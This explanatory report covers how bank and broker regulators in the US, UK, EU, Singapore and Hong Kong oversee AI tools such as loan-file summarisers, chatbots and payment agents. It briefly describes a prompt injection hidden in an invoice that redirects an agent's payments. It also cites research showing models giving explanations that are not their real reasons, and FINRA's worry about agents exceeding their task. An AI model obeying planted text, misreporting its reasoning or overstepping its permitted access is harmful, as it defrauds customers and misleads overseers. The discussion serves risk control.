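Supervisors can examine a bank's AI tools on a routine visit, whereas officials usually look into a hospital's AI scribe only after something has gone wrong. Banks lend out money that depositors may ask for at any time. If a bank fails, the US government covers up to $250,000 per depositor from a fund that insured banks pay into. Legislators therefore let supervisors inspect banks without waiting for a complaint.

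The OCC supervises national banks, while state-chartered banks are supervised by their state's banking agency and either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. Before an examination, the examiners usually ask the bank for documents such as policies, committee minutes and test results for important software. They then interview staff, recheck a sample of the bank's work and report to its board. They also rate the bank from 1 (the best) to 5 on several subjects, including the quality of its management. A badly controlled AI tool would be most likely to hurt the management rating.

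If examiners find a serious weakness, they can issue a "matter requiring attention", a written finding that the bank has to correct. If the bank does not correct it, the agency can take enforcement action, such as issuing a formal order or a fine. According to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*, the OCC may take enforcement action against a large or complex bank for practices that would not lead to a similar response at a community bank, which is a small local lender.

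### Model risk management

Bank examiners have long dealt with quantitative models, which can produce wrong results that look reliable. Banks use these models to estimate, for example, how likely a borrower is to default or how much a trading desk could lose in a day. In January 2012 JPMorgan Chase adopted a new model for estimating trading losses. It roughly halved the risk that one desk reported, partly because a spreadsheet divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, as intended. The desk kept building up its positions and lost about $6 billion. The bank's own inquiry found that staff had copied data into the spreadsheets by hand and that the model's reviewers had been under pressure to finish quickly.

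Model risk management is the set of procedures meant to catch such mistakes. It has three parts.

During development, a model's builders write down its purpose, choose its data and test it. If the model predicts defaults on car loans, they would test it on borrowers whose records they had not used to build it, and on loans from a different period.

In validation, people who did not build the model try to find out what is wrong with it. They check whether its design makes sense and compare its predictions with what happened. US supervisors call these checks conceptual soundness and outcomes analysis. If the model gave 10,000 borrowers an average default risk of 3 per cent, about 300 of them should have defaulted. If 450 did, the bank needs to adjust or replace the model. Supervisors also expect "effective challenge" from the reviewers, which the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model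 Risk Management* (2026) describes as critical analysis by experts with enough knowledge to find faults, enough independence to report them and enough standing to get them corrected.

Governance and monitoring continue as long as the bank uses the model. The bank keeps an inventory of its models, names someone responsible for each, documents decisions and checks whether performance worsens as customers or markets change. Internal auditors check that staff follow the procedure. The effort should match the stakes, so a model that influences a large loan portfolio needs much closer attention than one that forecasts demand for stationery.

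### Why a language model fits poorly

A model that predicts loan defaults produces one number for one purpose, but the loan officer's summariser, the tool that might leave out an applicant's second income, can produce any text. Nothing stops a loan officer from asking it whether the applicant seems honest, a use that no one has tested. The validator therefore has to test the product as the bank has configured it, including the instructions that limit what staff can ask, because no one could test the underlying model for every possible use.

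There is also no single correct summary of a loan file. Two good loan officers would summarise the same file differently, and no later event shows which summary was better. Even if the borrower repays the loan, that does not prove the summary was accurate. The validator can instead ask experienced loan officers to read a sample of files and list the facts that any acceptable summary must contain, such as every income, debt and missed payment. She can then count the facts that each summary omits or invents. This checklist does not measure whether a summary gives each fact the right weight.

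The answers also vary between runs, so a clean result may be luck. Suppose the tool drops a second income in 4 per cent of runs, and 20 of the test files contain one. If the validator runs each file once, she has about a 44 per cent chance of seeing no omissions (0.96 to the power of 20). If she runs each file five times, the chance falls to about 2 per cent, provided the runs are independent. They will not be entirely independent, because the tool may fail on an unusual payslip every time and on an ordinary one never, so testing more files is more useful than repeating runs. With 200 files and five runs each, she has 1,000 summaries to check, which takes 50 hours at three minutes each.

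Many developers save this time by using a second language model as the grader, which gives the validator two models to assess. She should have people mark a sample of the same summaries and count the omissions the grader missed. A grader that overlooks the same unusual payslips as the tool would make the tool appear better than it is.

Conceptual soundness is harder still to assess. A validator can ask why a default model uses the ratio of debt to income and get a sensible answer. No one can give a comparable account of the billions of numbers inside a language model, and the supplier rarely discloses all the text it used in training. Banks have met a milder version of this problem with models they buy from suppliers. In the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the agencies accept that suppliers may withhold code, data and methods, but describe it as sound practice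 for the bank to understand the product's design and development data and to monitor its results. For models whose theory is difficult to evaluate, they suggest comparison with other models instead. A validator could do this by running two suppliers' summarisers on the same files and investigating where the summaries differ.

Finally, the supplier can change a generative model, whereas a loan-default model stays the same until the bank alters it. Makers of medical devices face the same problem, and a bank can negotiate the same contract terms as they do. But suppliers eventually retire old versions, so the bank also has to rerun its test files whenever the supplier changes the model or the bank changes its instructions to the model. Fifty hours of checking looks manageable for one annual review, but much less so if the model changes every two months.

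### From the 2011 guidance to its 2026 replacement

For fifteen years the main American text on model risk was a document that the Federal Reserve issued as SR 11-7 and the OCC as Bulletin 2011-12. The FDIC adopted it in 2017, mainly for banks with more than $1 billion in assets. The agencies defined a model as a quantitative method that turns inputs, including qualitative ones such as an expert's opinion, into numerical estimates. A language model that writes a credit memo did not clearly meet this definition, although many banks put such tools through their model risk procedures.

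On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced this guidance with a shorter text (SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve, Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC). In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew its examiners' handbook on the subject and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models. The definition of a model now covers only "complex" quantitative methods. It excludes simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules without any statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, a small minority of the more than 4,000 banks in the country. They also state that supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance.

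In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic models from the guidance, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, so it applies to a machine-learning model that scores applicants but not to a language model that summarises their files.

The summariser is still subject to supervision despite the exclusion. The same footnote says that "a banking organization's risk management and governance practices should guide" the controls on tools the guidance leaves out. Under a second footnote, the agencies can still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. Examiners can also use the agencies' 2023 guidance on suppliers. The bank therefore remains responsible for managing the tool's risks, but it no longer has shared guidance on good practice.

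The boundary is also unclear because the agencies defined neither "generative" nor "agentic" in the guidance. A bank might use a language model to sort complaints into categories. The model generates text, but the bank keeps only a label, and a conventional classifier doing the same job would be covered if it met the definition of a model. Or the summariser might extract an applicant's income and pass it to a scoring model. The extraction tool falls outside the guidance and the scoring model inside it, but an error in the extracted income would make the score wrong. A careful validator would treat the extracted income as input data for the scoring model, because the guidance covers the quality of that data.

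When the agencies issued the new guidance, they promised to publish "in the near future" a request for information on model risk management, particularly banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request lets banks, suppliers and the public send evidence before an agency drafts anything. The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) include no such request between 24 April and 2 June, and it is unclear whether one followed later in the year. The OCC still treated the exclusion as current in November, when it issued a separate document for the excluded tools.

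### The OCC's framework for examiners

That document, Bulletin 2026-54, is the framework of 4 November 2026 on "super intelligence", the term federal agencies now use for AI. The OCC says the framework applies more to generative and agentic systems because the April guidance covers the rest. OCC staff prepared it with the help of AI, and a person reviewed, edited and approved the text. The agency expects the framework to change.

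The framework has sixteen components, which the OCC groups under six pillars. Two components, human oversight and cybersecurity, each appear under two pillars.

| Pillar | Components | What an examiner might ask about a summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | May staff use it on business loans, or only on car loans? |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | What happens to an applicant if it omits an income? |
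| Control | Human oversight; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity | Who checks the summary, and against which documents? |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human oversight; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | Which executive hears about errors? |
| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | Can loan officers work without it for a week? |
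| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; suppliers; internal audit and independent challenge | Did anyone test it again after the last change of model? |

Most of these subjects would be familiar to any examiner, as the OCC intends. It tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and it does not require banks to decide how much AI risk they will accept. If a tool omits an income, the bank should manage the error as a credit and compliance risk. According to Morrison Foerster's description of the framework, principles of model risk management "may be instructive", but the bank can adjust the extent, frequency and independence of its checks to a model's variable output, how fast it changes and its dependence on a supplier. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance, which matters because a tool that performs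 very well on average can still omit a fact that decides a loan.

The OCC says that the framework sets no expectations for banks and that examiners should adapt their work to each bank's size and complexity. Even so, compliance officers who know the questions in advance will probably prepare answers to them.

### Ranking four tools

The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers, based on the principle that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of failure or misuse grow. A bank may classify a tool by those consequences, by how much agency the software has and by the degree of human oversight, and need not consider its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

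Applying the three factors to four tools in the same bank gives a ranking like this one.

| Tool | Consequence of failure | Agency transferred | Human oversight | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting assistant for internal emails | Clumsy or wrong text, usually easy to correct | Almost none | The author reads every draft | Lowest |
| Call summariser | The record omits a complaint or a customer's financial difficulty | Some, since colleagues rely on what it keeps | Staff skim it between calls | Second lowest |
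| Credit-memo writer | The bank refuses a sound loan or makes a bad one | More, since it selects the facts for a decision | A loan officer edits the memo and a colleague decides | Second highest |
| Payment-making agent | Money reaches the wrong account and may not come back | Most, since it acts | Approval of each payment, or monitoring of them all | Highest |

The order depends on what each tool can affect and how often the bank uses it. If the payment agent can only move up to $50 at a time between a customer's own accounts, its mistakes are small and easy to reverse, and a memo writer that influences $20 million business loans should rank above it. The call summariser could also rank higher because of the number of calls it handles. An error in one call affects one customer, but if a bank handles 10,000 calls a day and the summariser leaves out the word "complaint" in 1 per cent of them,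 the bank fails to record up to 100 complaints a day, depending on how many callers complain.

The risk from the payment agent depends on how people oversee it. Suppose it makes 2,000 supplier payments a day, averaging $500. With a human in the loop, a member of staff approves each payment. If each approval takes 30 seconds, the bank needs almost 17 hours of staff time a day, which removes much of the benefit of using the agent. With a human on the loop, someone watches the payments and has the authority and practical ability to stop them. Suppose a fraudster then hides text in an invoice that makes the agent send every later payment to the fraudster's account. If the agent works an eight-hour day and the person watching notices after an hour, the bank has sent the fraudster 250 payments, or $125,000. A limit on the hourly total and human approval for any new payee would prevent most of that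 loss and take far less time than approving every payment.

The April guidance gives the same bank little help with any of the four. It does not cover the language models, and it would not cover a payment agent that follows fixed rules either, because such software is not a "model". The OCC's framework is therefore more useful for the riskiest tool, although it offers less guidance on how to validate one.

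Sorting tools into tiers can also hide risks. In an essay on category errors, the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) recalls that before 2008, regulators and investors treated all AAA-rated debt as similarly safe, whether it was a company's debt or a complicated bundle of risky mortgage securities. A bank that puts forty tools in its lowest tier might likewise stop looking at the differences between them. If all forty run on one supplier's model, a single bad update would affect them together, and ranking the tools one by one would not reveal this.

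### The state examiners' guide

The OCC's framework covers only the banks the OCC supervises. State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). In September 2026 their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published its own guide, which gives examiners questions to ask, documents to request and risk tiers. Examiners can choose whether to use these tools, as with the OCC's framework.

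The guide probably matters most for small banks. Most state-chartered banks are far below the $30 billion level at which the federal agencies expect their model guidance to be relevant, and few employ anyone who could validate a language model. A small bank typically buys its summariser as part of a larger software package. An examiner can reasonably ask it for an inventory, a contract that limits what the supplier does with customer data, and a record that someone has checked sample outputs. If the examiner asked for 50 hours of testing after every update, the bank would be more likely to stop using the tool, or stop telling examiners about it, than to do the testing.

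### Is non-binding guidance enough?

In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Patrick Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, accepts that recent federal guidance stopped short of rules but argues that examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. There is a good case for this view. A binding rule on language models written in 2023 would have covered chatbots but missed agents, and an agency can revise guidance much faster than a regulation. Examiners also don't need an AI rule to call a payment agent unsafe if it has no spending limit.

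The OCC also warns that too little investment in new technology "may present material risks to long-term bank performance" (quoted in RegReport, *OCC system risk report emphasizes innovation; economic, cyber risks eyed*, 2025). Detailed rules could discourage a bank from adopting a tool that detects fraud better than its staff do.

Banks are divided between wanting freedom and wanting certainty. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), which represents retail banks, told the White House's science office that a lack of regulatory clarity creates barriers. The April guidance did little to remove them for generative AI. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, objects that the agencies left bankers to sort out many concerns, especially about agents. It cites a report that lawsuits in the United States related to generative AI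 grew by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025. The figure is less alarming than it looks, since hardly anyone used generative AI in 2021 and the lawsuits are not confined to banks. The article also points out that standard insurance policies leave gaps, which matters in practice to a bank that relies on its own judgement.

The dispute is largely about what examiners may do before a bank loses money. Guidance without legal force can still change behaviour if examiners are free to criticise a bank that has plainly neglected the subject. The 2011 guidance worked this way in practice, and some banks complained that examiners treated it as law. The federal agencies have since narrowed that freedom. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that the OCC and FDIC want examiners to concentrate more on material financial risks and less on process and documentation. But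 an untested summariser is a problem of process and documentation until it fails, and several of the OCC's sixteen components, such as auditability and reporting, are almost entirely about these matters.

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wants the agencies to withdraw these limits on criticism. She argues that they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with risks that AI makes possible, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The agencies would reply that examiners used to spend too much effort on paperwork that didn't affect whether a bank would survive. Both arguments can be right. A missing signature on a test report for the drafting assistant deserves little attention, but failing to test the payment agent at all is a material risk even before a payment goes wrong. Non-binding guidance is enough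 if examiners can act on that failure, but the new standards leave some doubt about whether they can.

The OCC has meanwhile proposed narrowing its general guidelines on risk governance, which require the boards of large banks to approve and oversee a formal risk management framework. The guidelines would apply only to the eight or so largest and most complex banks, though the OCC would keep the power to add others whose operations are highly complex or present a heightened risk (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). If the OCC adopts this change, a bank with $200 billion in assets would ordinarily not have to meet these standards, even though governance is supposed to make up for the lack of binding rules on generative AI.

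### The United Kingdom, the European Union, Singapore and Hong Kong

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out principles for model risk management that took effect in May 2024. They define a model much as American supervisors did in 2011, but also include qualitative output. A credit memo that a language model writes can therefore count as a model's output in Britain, while the American guidance excludes it. The principles cover classification, governance, development, independent validation and the measures a bank takes when a model performs badly. They apply to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital, and each bank must make a named senior manager responsible.

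The PRA's principles are expectations, and its supervisors can hold a bank to them more directly than American examiners can. But Britain has no banking rules specifically for generative AI. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat customers, for taking a "wait and see" approach. It asked the Authority for practical guidance by the end of 2026, and called for stress tests of how the financial system would cope with an AI-driven shock.

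Banks in the European Union have more binding law to follow, though little of it concerns the quality of AI-written summaries. Under the AI Act, banks can meet some of their duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring, including monitoring, by following their existing governance rules. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks to keep a register of their technology contracts, test their systems and plan for the failure or replacement of important suppliers. It also lets EU authorities oversee critical suppliers directly. The first list of these suppliers, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, through which many banks use language models. None of the 19 is mainly a developer of language models.

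The European Central Bank has set out detailed expectations for machine learning in the models that banks use to calculate capital, but these don't apply to a tool that summarises documents. It oversees banks' use of generative AI through its ordinary supervision, and its priorities for 2026 to 2028 include examining that use more closely. The European Banking Authority, which coordinates national supervisors, compared the AI Act with banking law in 2025, found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines.

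Singapore has come closest to covering all kinds of AI in a single text. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines that would cover generative AI and agents as well as older models, at every type of financial institution. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI and assess each use by its impact, complexity and how heavily they rely on it. The authority took comments until the end of January 2026 and proposed giving firms twelve months to adapt after it issues the final version.

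Singapore's test differs from the OCC's in how it treats complexity. A sophisticated drafting assistant would get a higher rating under Singapore's test because nobody can fully explain its errors, but it would rank near the bottom under the OCC's as long as little depends on it. The OCC's approach seems better at directing attention to simple software with dangerous powers, and Singapore's at catching a tool whose owners believe it is harmless because they do not understand how it fails. A bank that operates in both places can satisfy both regulators by using the higher of the two ratings.

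Hong Kong's regulators have written more specifically about language models. In August 2024 the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which supervises banks, told them to keep a human in the loop during the early stage of using generative AI with customers, and to tell customers when they are dealing with generative AI. The authority also runs a sandbox where banks test such tools and get feedback from supervisors before using them more widely.

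The Securities and Futures Commission, which licenses Hong Kong's brokers and fund managers, went further in November 2024. It classes the use of a language model to give clients investment recommendations, advice or research as high-risk. A firm that does so must validate the model, have a person check the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the client, and test whether rewording the question changes the answer. This last requirement addresses the variability that makes language models hard to validate. The circular took effect at once, but the commission recognised that some firms would need time and promised to be pragmatic in assessing compliance.

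## AI in lending decisions and in messages to customers and investors

Bank examiners mainly assess an AI summariser for the losses and breaches it could cause the bank. Other rules protect customers. US law has required lenders since the 1970s to tell applicants why they were refused a loan, and stockbrokers must give customers fair information and keep records in case of a dispute. These duties apply whether a person, a spreadsheet or a language model does the work.

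### What a refusal notice must contain

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex, age or marital status. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B, which requires a lender to send an adverse action notice when it turns an applicant down. According to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, the notice must include the decision, the lender's name and address, a statement of the applicant's rights and the name of the federal agency that oversees the lender. The lender must also either give its specific reasons or tell applicants that they have 60 days to ask for them. If they ask, the lender has 30 days to reply.

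The notice is generally due within 30 days of a complete application, meaning one with all the information the lender normally considers. In an example from Wipfli's *Adverse action notice requirements and how lenders can avoid risk*, a lender receives proof that an applicant's income is too low for the loan and has 30 days from then to send the notice. If the last document needed arrives on 3 March, the notice is due by 2 April, however long the lender's software takes. When a credit report contributed to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires further details so that the applicant can check the report for errors.

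Regulation B requires the lender to state its specific, principal reasons. Writing that the applicant fell short of "internal standards" or a qualifying score is not enough. The official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered. If a loan officer decided by judgement, the reasons must relate to the parts of the file she reviewed. If the decision came from a scoring system, the reasons must relate to the factors the system scored, even if the applicant would not see how those factors relate to credit.

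A lender can also deny someone credit through a chatbot without intending to. According to the CFPB, a lender that tells a consumer it would not approve a mortgage because of a past bankruptcy has denied an application. If a chatbot asks about someone's finances and then gives a similar answer, the lender has probably denied an application too and owes that person a notice. An applicant can sue over a missing or inaccurate notice for actual losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages.

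### What the consumer bureau withdrew

In May 2022 the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit even when they use complex algorithms. Cooley's *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022) explains that lenders might be breaking the law by using models too complex for them to state the reason for a refusal.

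The CFPB withdrew this circular on 12 May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. Another circular, 2023-03, told lenders not to tick the nearest reason on the bureau's sample form if it did not reflect their actual reason. That circular appears to still be in place, but a lender should confirm its status before citing it. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* lists which documents the bureau has kept.

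The withdrawal did not change lenders' legal duties to applicants, because the 2022 circular only explained a statute and a regulation that both remain in force. But federal enforcement has become less likely. Morgan Lewis reports that the bureau has dismissed most of its enforcement actions since February 2025. Applicants can still sue, and state attorneys general can bring cases.

### A refusal, step by step

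Suppose Tom Price applies for a $12,000 car loan, which he would repay at $290 a month over four years. His job pays $3,400 a month after tax. Weekend delivery work brings in another $900, in small, irregular payments from an app. He pays $1,250 a month in rent and $280 on an older loan. The lender refuses anyone whose rent and debt payments, including the new loan, would exceed 45 per cent of income. Price's would total $1,820, which is 42 per cent of his $4,300 income, so he qualifies.

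A language model summarises a loan applicant's bank statements. The summary leaves out his delivery income but includes two overdrafts and three payments to a betting site. The loan officer divides $1,820 by $3,400, gets 54 per cent and declines the loan because of that ratio. She then gives the model the file and the outcome, and asks it to draft the notice. The draft cites the overdrafts and gambling as possible signs of unstable finances. That explanation is plausible and every fact in it is in the file, but it isn't why she refused him. The model had no record of her reasoning, so it generated a reason that would fit such a refusal.

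The notice would be no more reliable if the model had made the decision itself, because, as with diagnosis software, the reasons it gives may not be the real ones. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues gave two language models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then often chose A on new questions where it was wrong. Only one of the 426 explanations the researchers reviewed supporting these wrong answers mentioned the pattern. Newer models may do better, but a lender would need evidence about the one it uses.

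To produce a lawful notice, the lender should record the reason when it makes the decision, before anyone drafts the text. In a safer design, the model only lists each deposit with its date, amount, payer and page number. Ordinary software then checks that each statement's opening balance, plus deposits and minus withdrawals, equals its closing balance. If the model has missed the delivery payments, the totals will not match and a person can look at the statement. This check will not catch deposits that the model found but labelled as gifts from friends, so the loan officer also needs to see which deposits the model left out of income.

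The lender then calculates the ratio using its written rule, and the system records a reason code with the decision, which supplies the wording for the notice. A language model can translate or simplify that wording, as long as the lender checks that the model has not added or changed a reason. Regulation B requires the lender to keep, for 25 months, the application and the information it used, so the lender should also keep the model's list of deposits.

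Even if the delivery income were still missing, this design would give the true reason for the refusal, that Price's income was insufficient for the amount he requested. The notice would be accurate about the decision, although the decision rested on a mistake. Regulation B does not require the lender to state the income it counted, but if the notice included the figure of $3,400 a month, Price would see that his delivery work was missing and could ask the lender to look again. The model's version might lead him to stop betting, apply again and be refused again.

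When a scoring system makes the decision, the lender needs a method for choosing the principal reasons for it. One method the CFPB accepts compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose Price scores 20 points for his payment burden against an average of 45, 10 for overdrafts against 25, and 30 for time in his job against 32. He falls short by 25, 15 and 2 points, so the notice should name the payment burden and the overdrafts. More complex models don't assign points in this way, so lenders use statistical methods to estimate how much each factor contributed. The withdrawn circular said that lenders had to be able to validate these estimates. That is still good advice, because an inaccurate estimate leads to an inaccurate notice.

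### Fair lending after April 2026

A lender can give its true reason for a decision and still discriminate. ECOA clearly forbids disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of race or sex. Disparate impact occurs when a practice treats everyone alike but puts one group at a disadvantage without sufficient business justification. Disparate impact is the greater concern with AI, because bank statements show where people shop, worship and send money, and a model that uses these details can disadvantage a group even without data on who belongs to it.

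On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a rule that removes disparate impact from Regulation B. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* notes that this is the first time the bureau has taken the position that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise such claims. The bureau received roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The rule, which took effect on 21 July, also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the rule also severely weakens the bureau's enforcement of fair lending.

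According to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026), the bureau concludes that ECOA's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" a protected characteristic does not refer to an action's effects. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will agree. Since 2024, courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Borrowers have five years to sue under ECOA, so a lender that stopped testing its models in 2026 could face a claim in 2031 under a different reading. The Supreme Court has recognised disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages.

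Some states have taken up these cases. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company. The state alleged that Earnest's underwriting model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average loan default rate at each applicant's college. It also alleged that Earnest automatically refused applicants who did not have at least a green card, failed to test its models for discrimination and sent some applicants inaccurate reasons for refusal. Earnest agreed to test its models and to set up a system for governing them.

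The case concerned a scoring model, but a lender that asked a language model to assess applicants could face the same allegations and would find them harder to rebut, because it could not list the factors the model had used. Federal policy has meanwhile moved away from the Massachusetts position on immigration status. In January 2026 the CFPB and the Department of Justice withdrew a 2023 joint statement on how ECOA applies when lenders consider immigration status, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawal of Joint Statement on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (2026).

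### Supervising what a chatbot tells investors

Nearly all US brokerage firms that deal with the public must belong to FINRA, a private regulator that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024) reminds firms that existing rules apply to any technology, including AI features inside products they buy from other companies, and creates no new requirements for generative AI. Rule 3110 requires a firm to have a supervisory system suited to its business. If a firm uses a language model to review employees' emails, for example, its procedures should cover data privacy, model risk management, and the model's accuracy and reliability.

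FINRA Rule 2210 governs firms' messages to the public. In its published answers on advertising, FINRA states that firms are as responsible for what AI writes as for what employees write. Messages must be fair and balanced, without false or exaggerated claims. A chatbot generally may not predict investment returns for retail customers, although the SEC has approved an exception for eligible clients. If the chatbot recommends a security to a retail customer, the SEC's Regulation Best Interest also requires the firm to act in that customer's best interest.

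How much supervision a message needs depends on how many people receive it. Bloomberg Tax's *FINRA Reminds Financial Firms How AI Use Poses Significant Risks* explains that one investor's conversation with a chatbot is probably "correspondence", which covers messages to 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days. Firms can review correspondence afterwards and need not read all of it. A standard answer sent to more than 25 retail investors in that period is probably a "retail communication", which a qualified supervisor, called a principal, must usually approve before first use.

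A generative chatbot's answers do not fit neatly into either category. If 5,000 customers ask whether a bond fund is safe, each may receive a slightly different answer, and no principal can approve them all in advance. But if the firm treated each answer as correspondence, it could give thousands of people the same misleading message without prior approval. A cautious firm would have a principal approve the facts and warnings that every answer about the fund must contain, then check a sample of the conversations.

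In July 2026 FINRA proposed letting each firm decide, based on risk, which retail communications need prior approval, such as those about complex products. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Seeks Comment on Making Communication Rules Principles-Based* reports FINRA's view that the current system is hard to apply to large volumes of AI-generated content. Comments closed on 11 September, and the current rule applies until the SEC approves a change. The proposal would make it easier for firms to run chatbots lawfully, but they would discover bad answers only after customers had read them.

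FINRA published its latest oversight report on 7 December 2026. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that 25 per cent of member firms have reported using generative AI, double the share a year earlier. FINRA is most concerned about agents, which may go beyond their intended task and build one invented fact on another. It suggests giving agents narrow access to systems, keeping them out of trading, payments and account changes, logging their activity in detail and deciding who can shut them down. A firm that followed these suggestions could let an agent prepare a customer's trade but not place it.

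### What to store from a chatbot exchange

SEC Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 specify which records brokerage firms must make and how long they must keep them. Firms must keep business communications for at least three years. Investment advisers, which follow a separate rule, must keep theirs for at least five. When AI is involved, it is difficult to decide which parts of an exchange count as communications.

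A customer might ask a broker's chatbot whether to move her savings into a bond fund, receive an answer and place an order. The firm's hidden instructions to the model and the documents the model retrieved would shape the answer. An employee might also use an AI tool to draft a follow-up email.

| Part of the exchange | Must the firm keep it? |
|---|---|
| Customer's question and chatbot's answer | Yes, for at least three years |
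| Customer's order | Yes, as an order record, for at least three years |
| Written complaint in the chat | Yes, for at least four years under FINRA's complaints rule |
| Information given or collected for a recommendation | Yes, generally for at least six years under the records rule for Regulation Best Interest |
| Follow-up email that the employee sent | Yes, for at least three years |
| Employee's prompts and unsent AI drafts | Unsettled |
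| Hidden instructions, documents consulted and model version | No express rule, but the firm may need them to explain an answer |

Duane Morris' *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026) confirms that neither the SEC nor FINRA has said whether prompts and their outputs are records. Diamond and Sheridan, in *AI Prompts and Responses*, find compelling arguments on both sides. A prompt may be a software command, like a formula typed into a spreadsheet, or it may serve the same purpose as an internal memo. Content seems a better test than format. An investigator would want to see a prompt like "make the risks sound smaller" because it is evidence of what the employee intended, while "check the spelling" is just a command. A firm cannot easily sort thousands of prompts by content, so the easiest safe policy is to keep them all. Diamond and Sheridan advise cautious firms to limit staff to approved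 platforms that preserve prompts and outputs.

FINRA's 2026 oversight report suggested that firms consider storing logs of prompts and outputs and tracking which model version they used and when. Firms should keep these records themselves, since a supplier with a zero-retention contract will not have a copy. Keeping them can conflict with the aim of holding as little customer data as possible, but the retention rule takes precedence for required records.

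The SEC has punished poor record-keeping much more heavily than any misuse of AI. It has imposed over $2.2 billion in penalties on firms that did not preserve employees' business texts and app messages, according to FindKnowDo's *SIFMA Calls on SEC to Amend Communications and Record Retention Rules*. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, wants the SEC to narrow the range of messages firms must keep. An employee who drafts client emails in a personal chatbot account creates a similar gap in the firm's records, because the firm cannot retrieve the conversation.

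The SEC may soon clarify the rules. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that the agency's agenda listed two record-keeping proposals for October. One would clarify or remove the phrase "business as such", which determines what messages brokers must keep. A narrower definition could settle whether an employee's AI prompt is a record.

### Penalties for false claims about AI

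Firms can also break the law by exaggerating how much AI they use, a practice called AI washing. In March 2024 the SEC announced its first settlements over AI washing, with two investment advisers. Delphia paid $225,000 over its claim to use clients' data in an AI system that picked investments. Global Predictions paid $175,000 over claims that included calling itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". That October, Rimar Capital and two of its executives agreed to pay $310,000 in penalties. The SEC said they had raised nearly $4 million from 45 investors by misrepresenting, among other things, how much they used AI in trading.

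These are small sums for the industry, but the SEC brought the cases under general prohibitions on misleading investors, without needing a rule on AI. Those prohibitions also cover a brochure that a language model has drafted and embellished. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) advises firms to keep descriptions of their AI accurate and balanced because of such charges.

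Last year's SEC exam priorities stressed what firms say about their AI, while this year's stress how firms protect themselves against AI-enabled threats such as cloned voices, according to Morrison Foerster, cited in *Six Takeaways From the SEC’s 2027 Exam Priorities* (Hunter, 2026). Examiners also plan to use AI, which could make it easier for them to compare a firm's marketing with its records.

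### The United Kingdom's Consumer Duty

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) takes a broader approach with its Consumer Duty, which came into force in July 2023 and requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial objectives. More detailed rules cover products, price, understanding and support. Firms must also monitor the results, and their boards must review them at least once a year.

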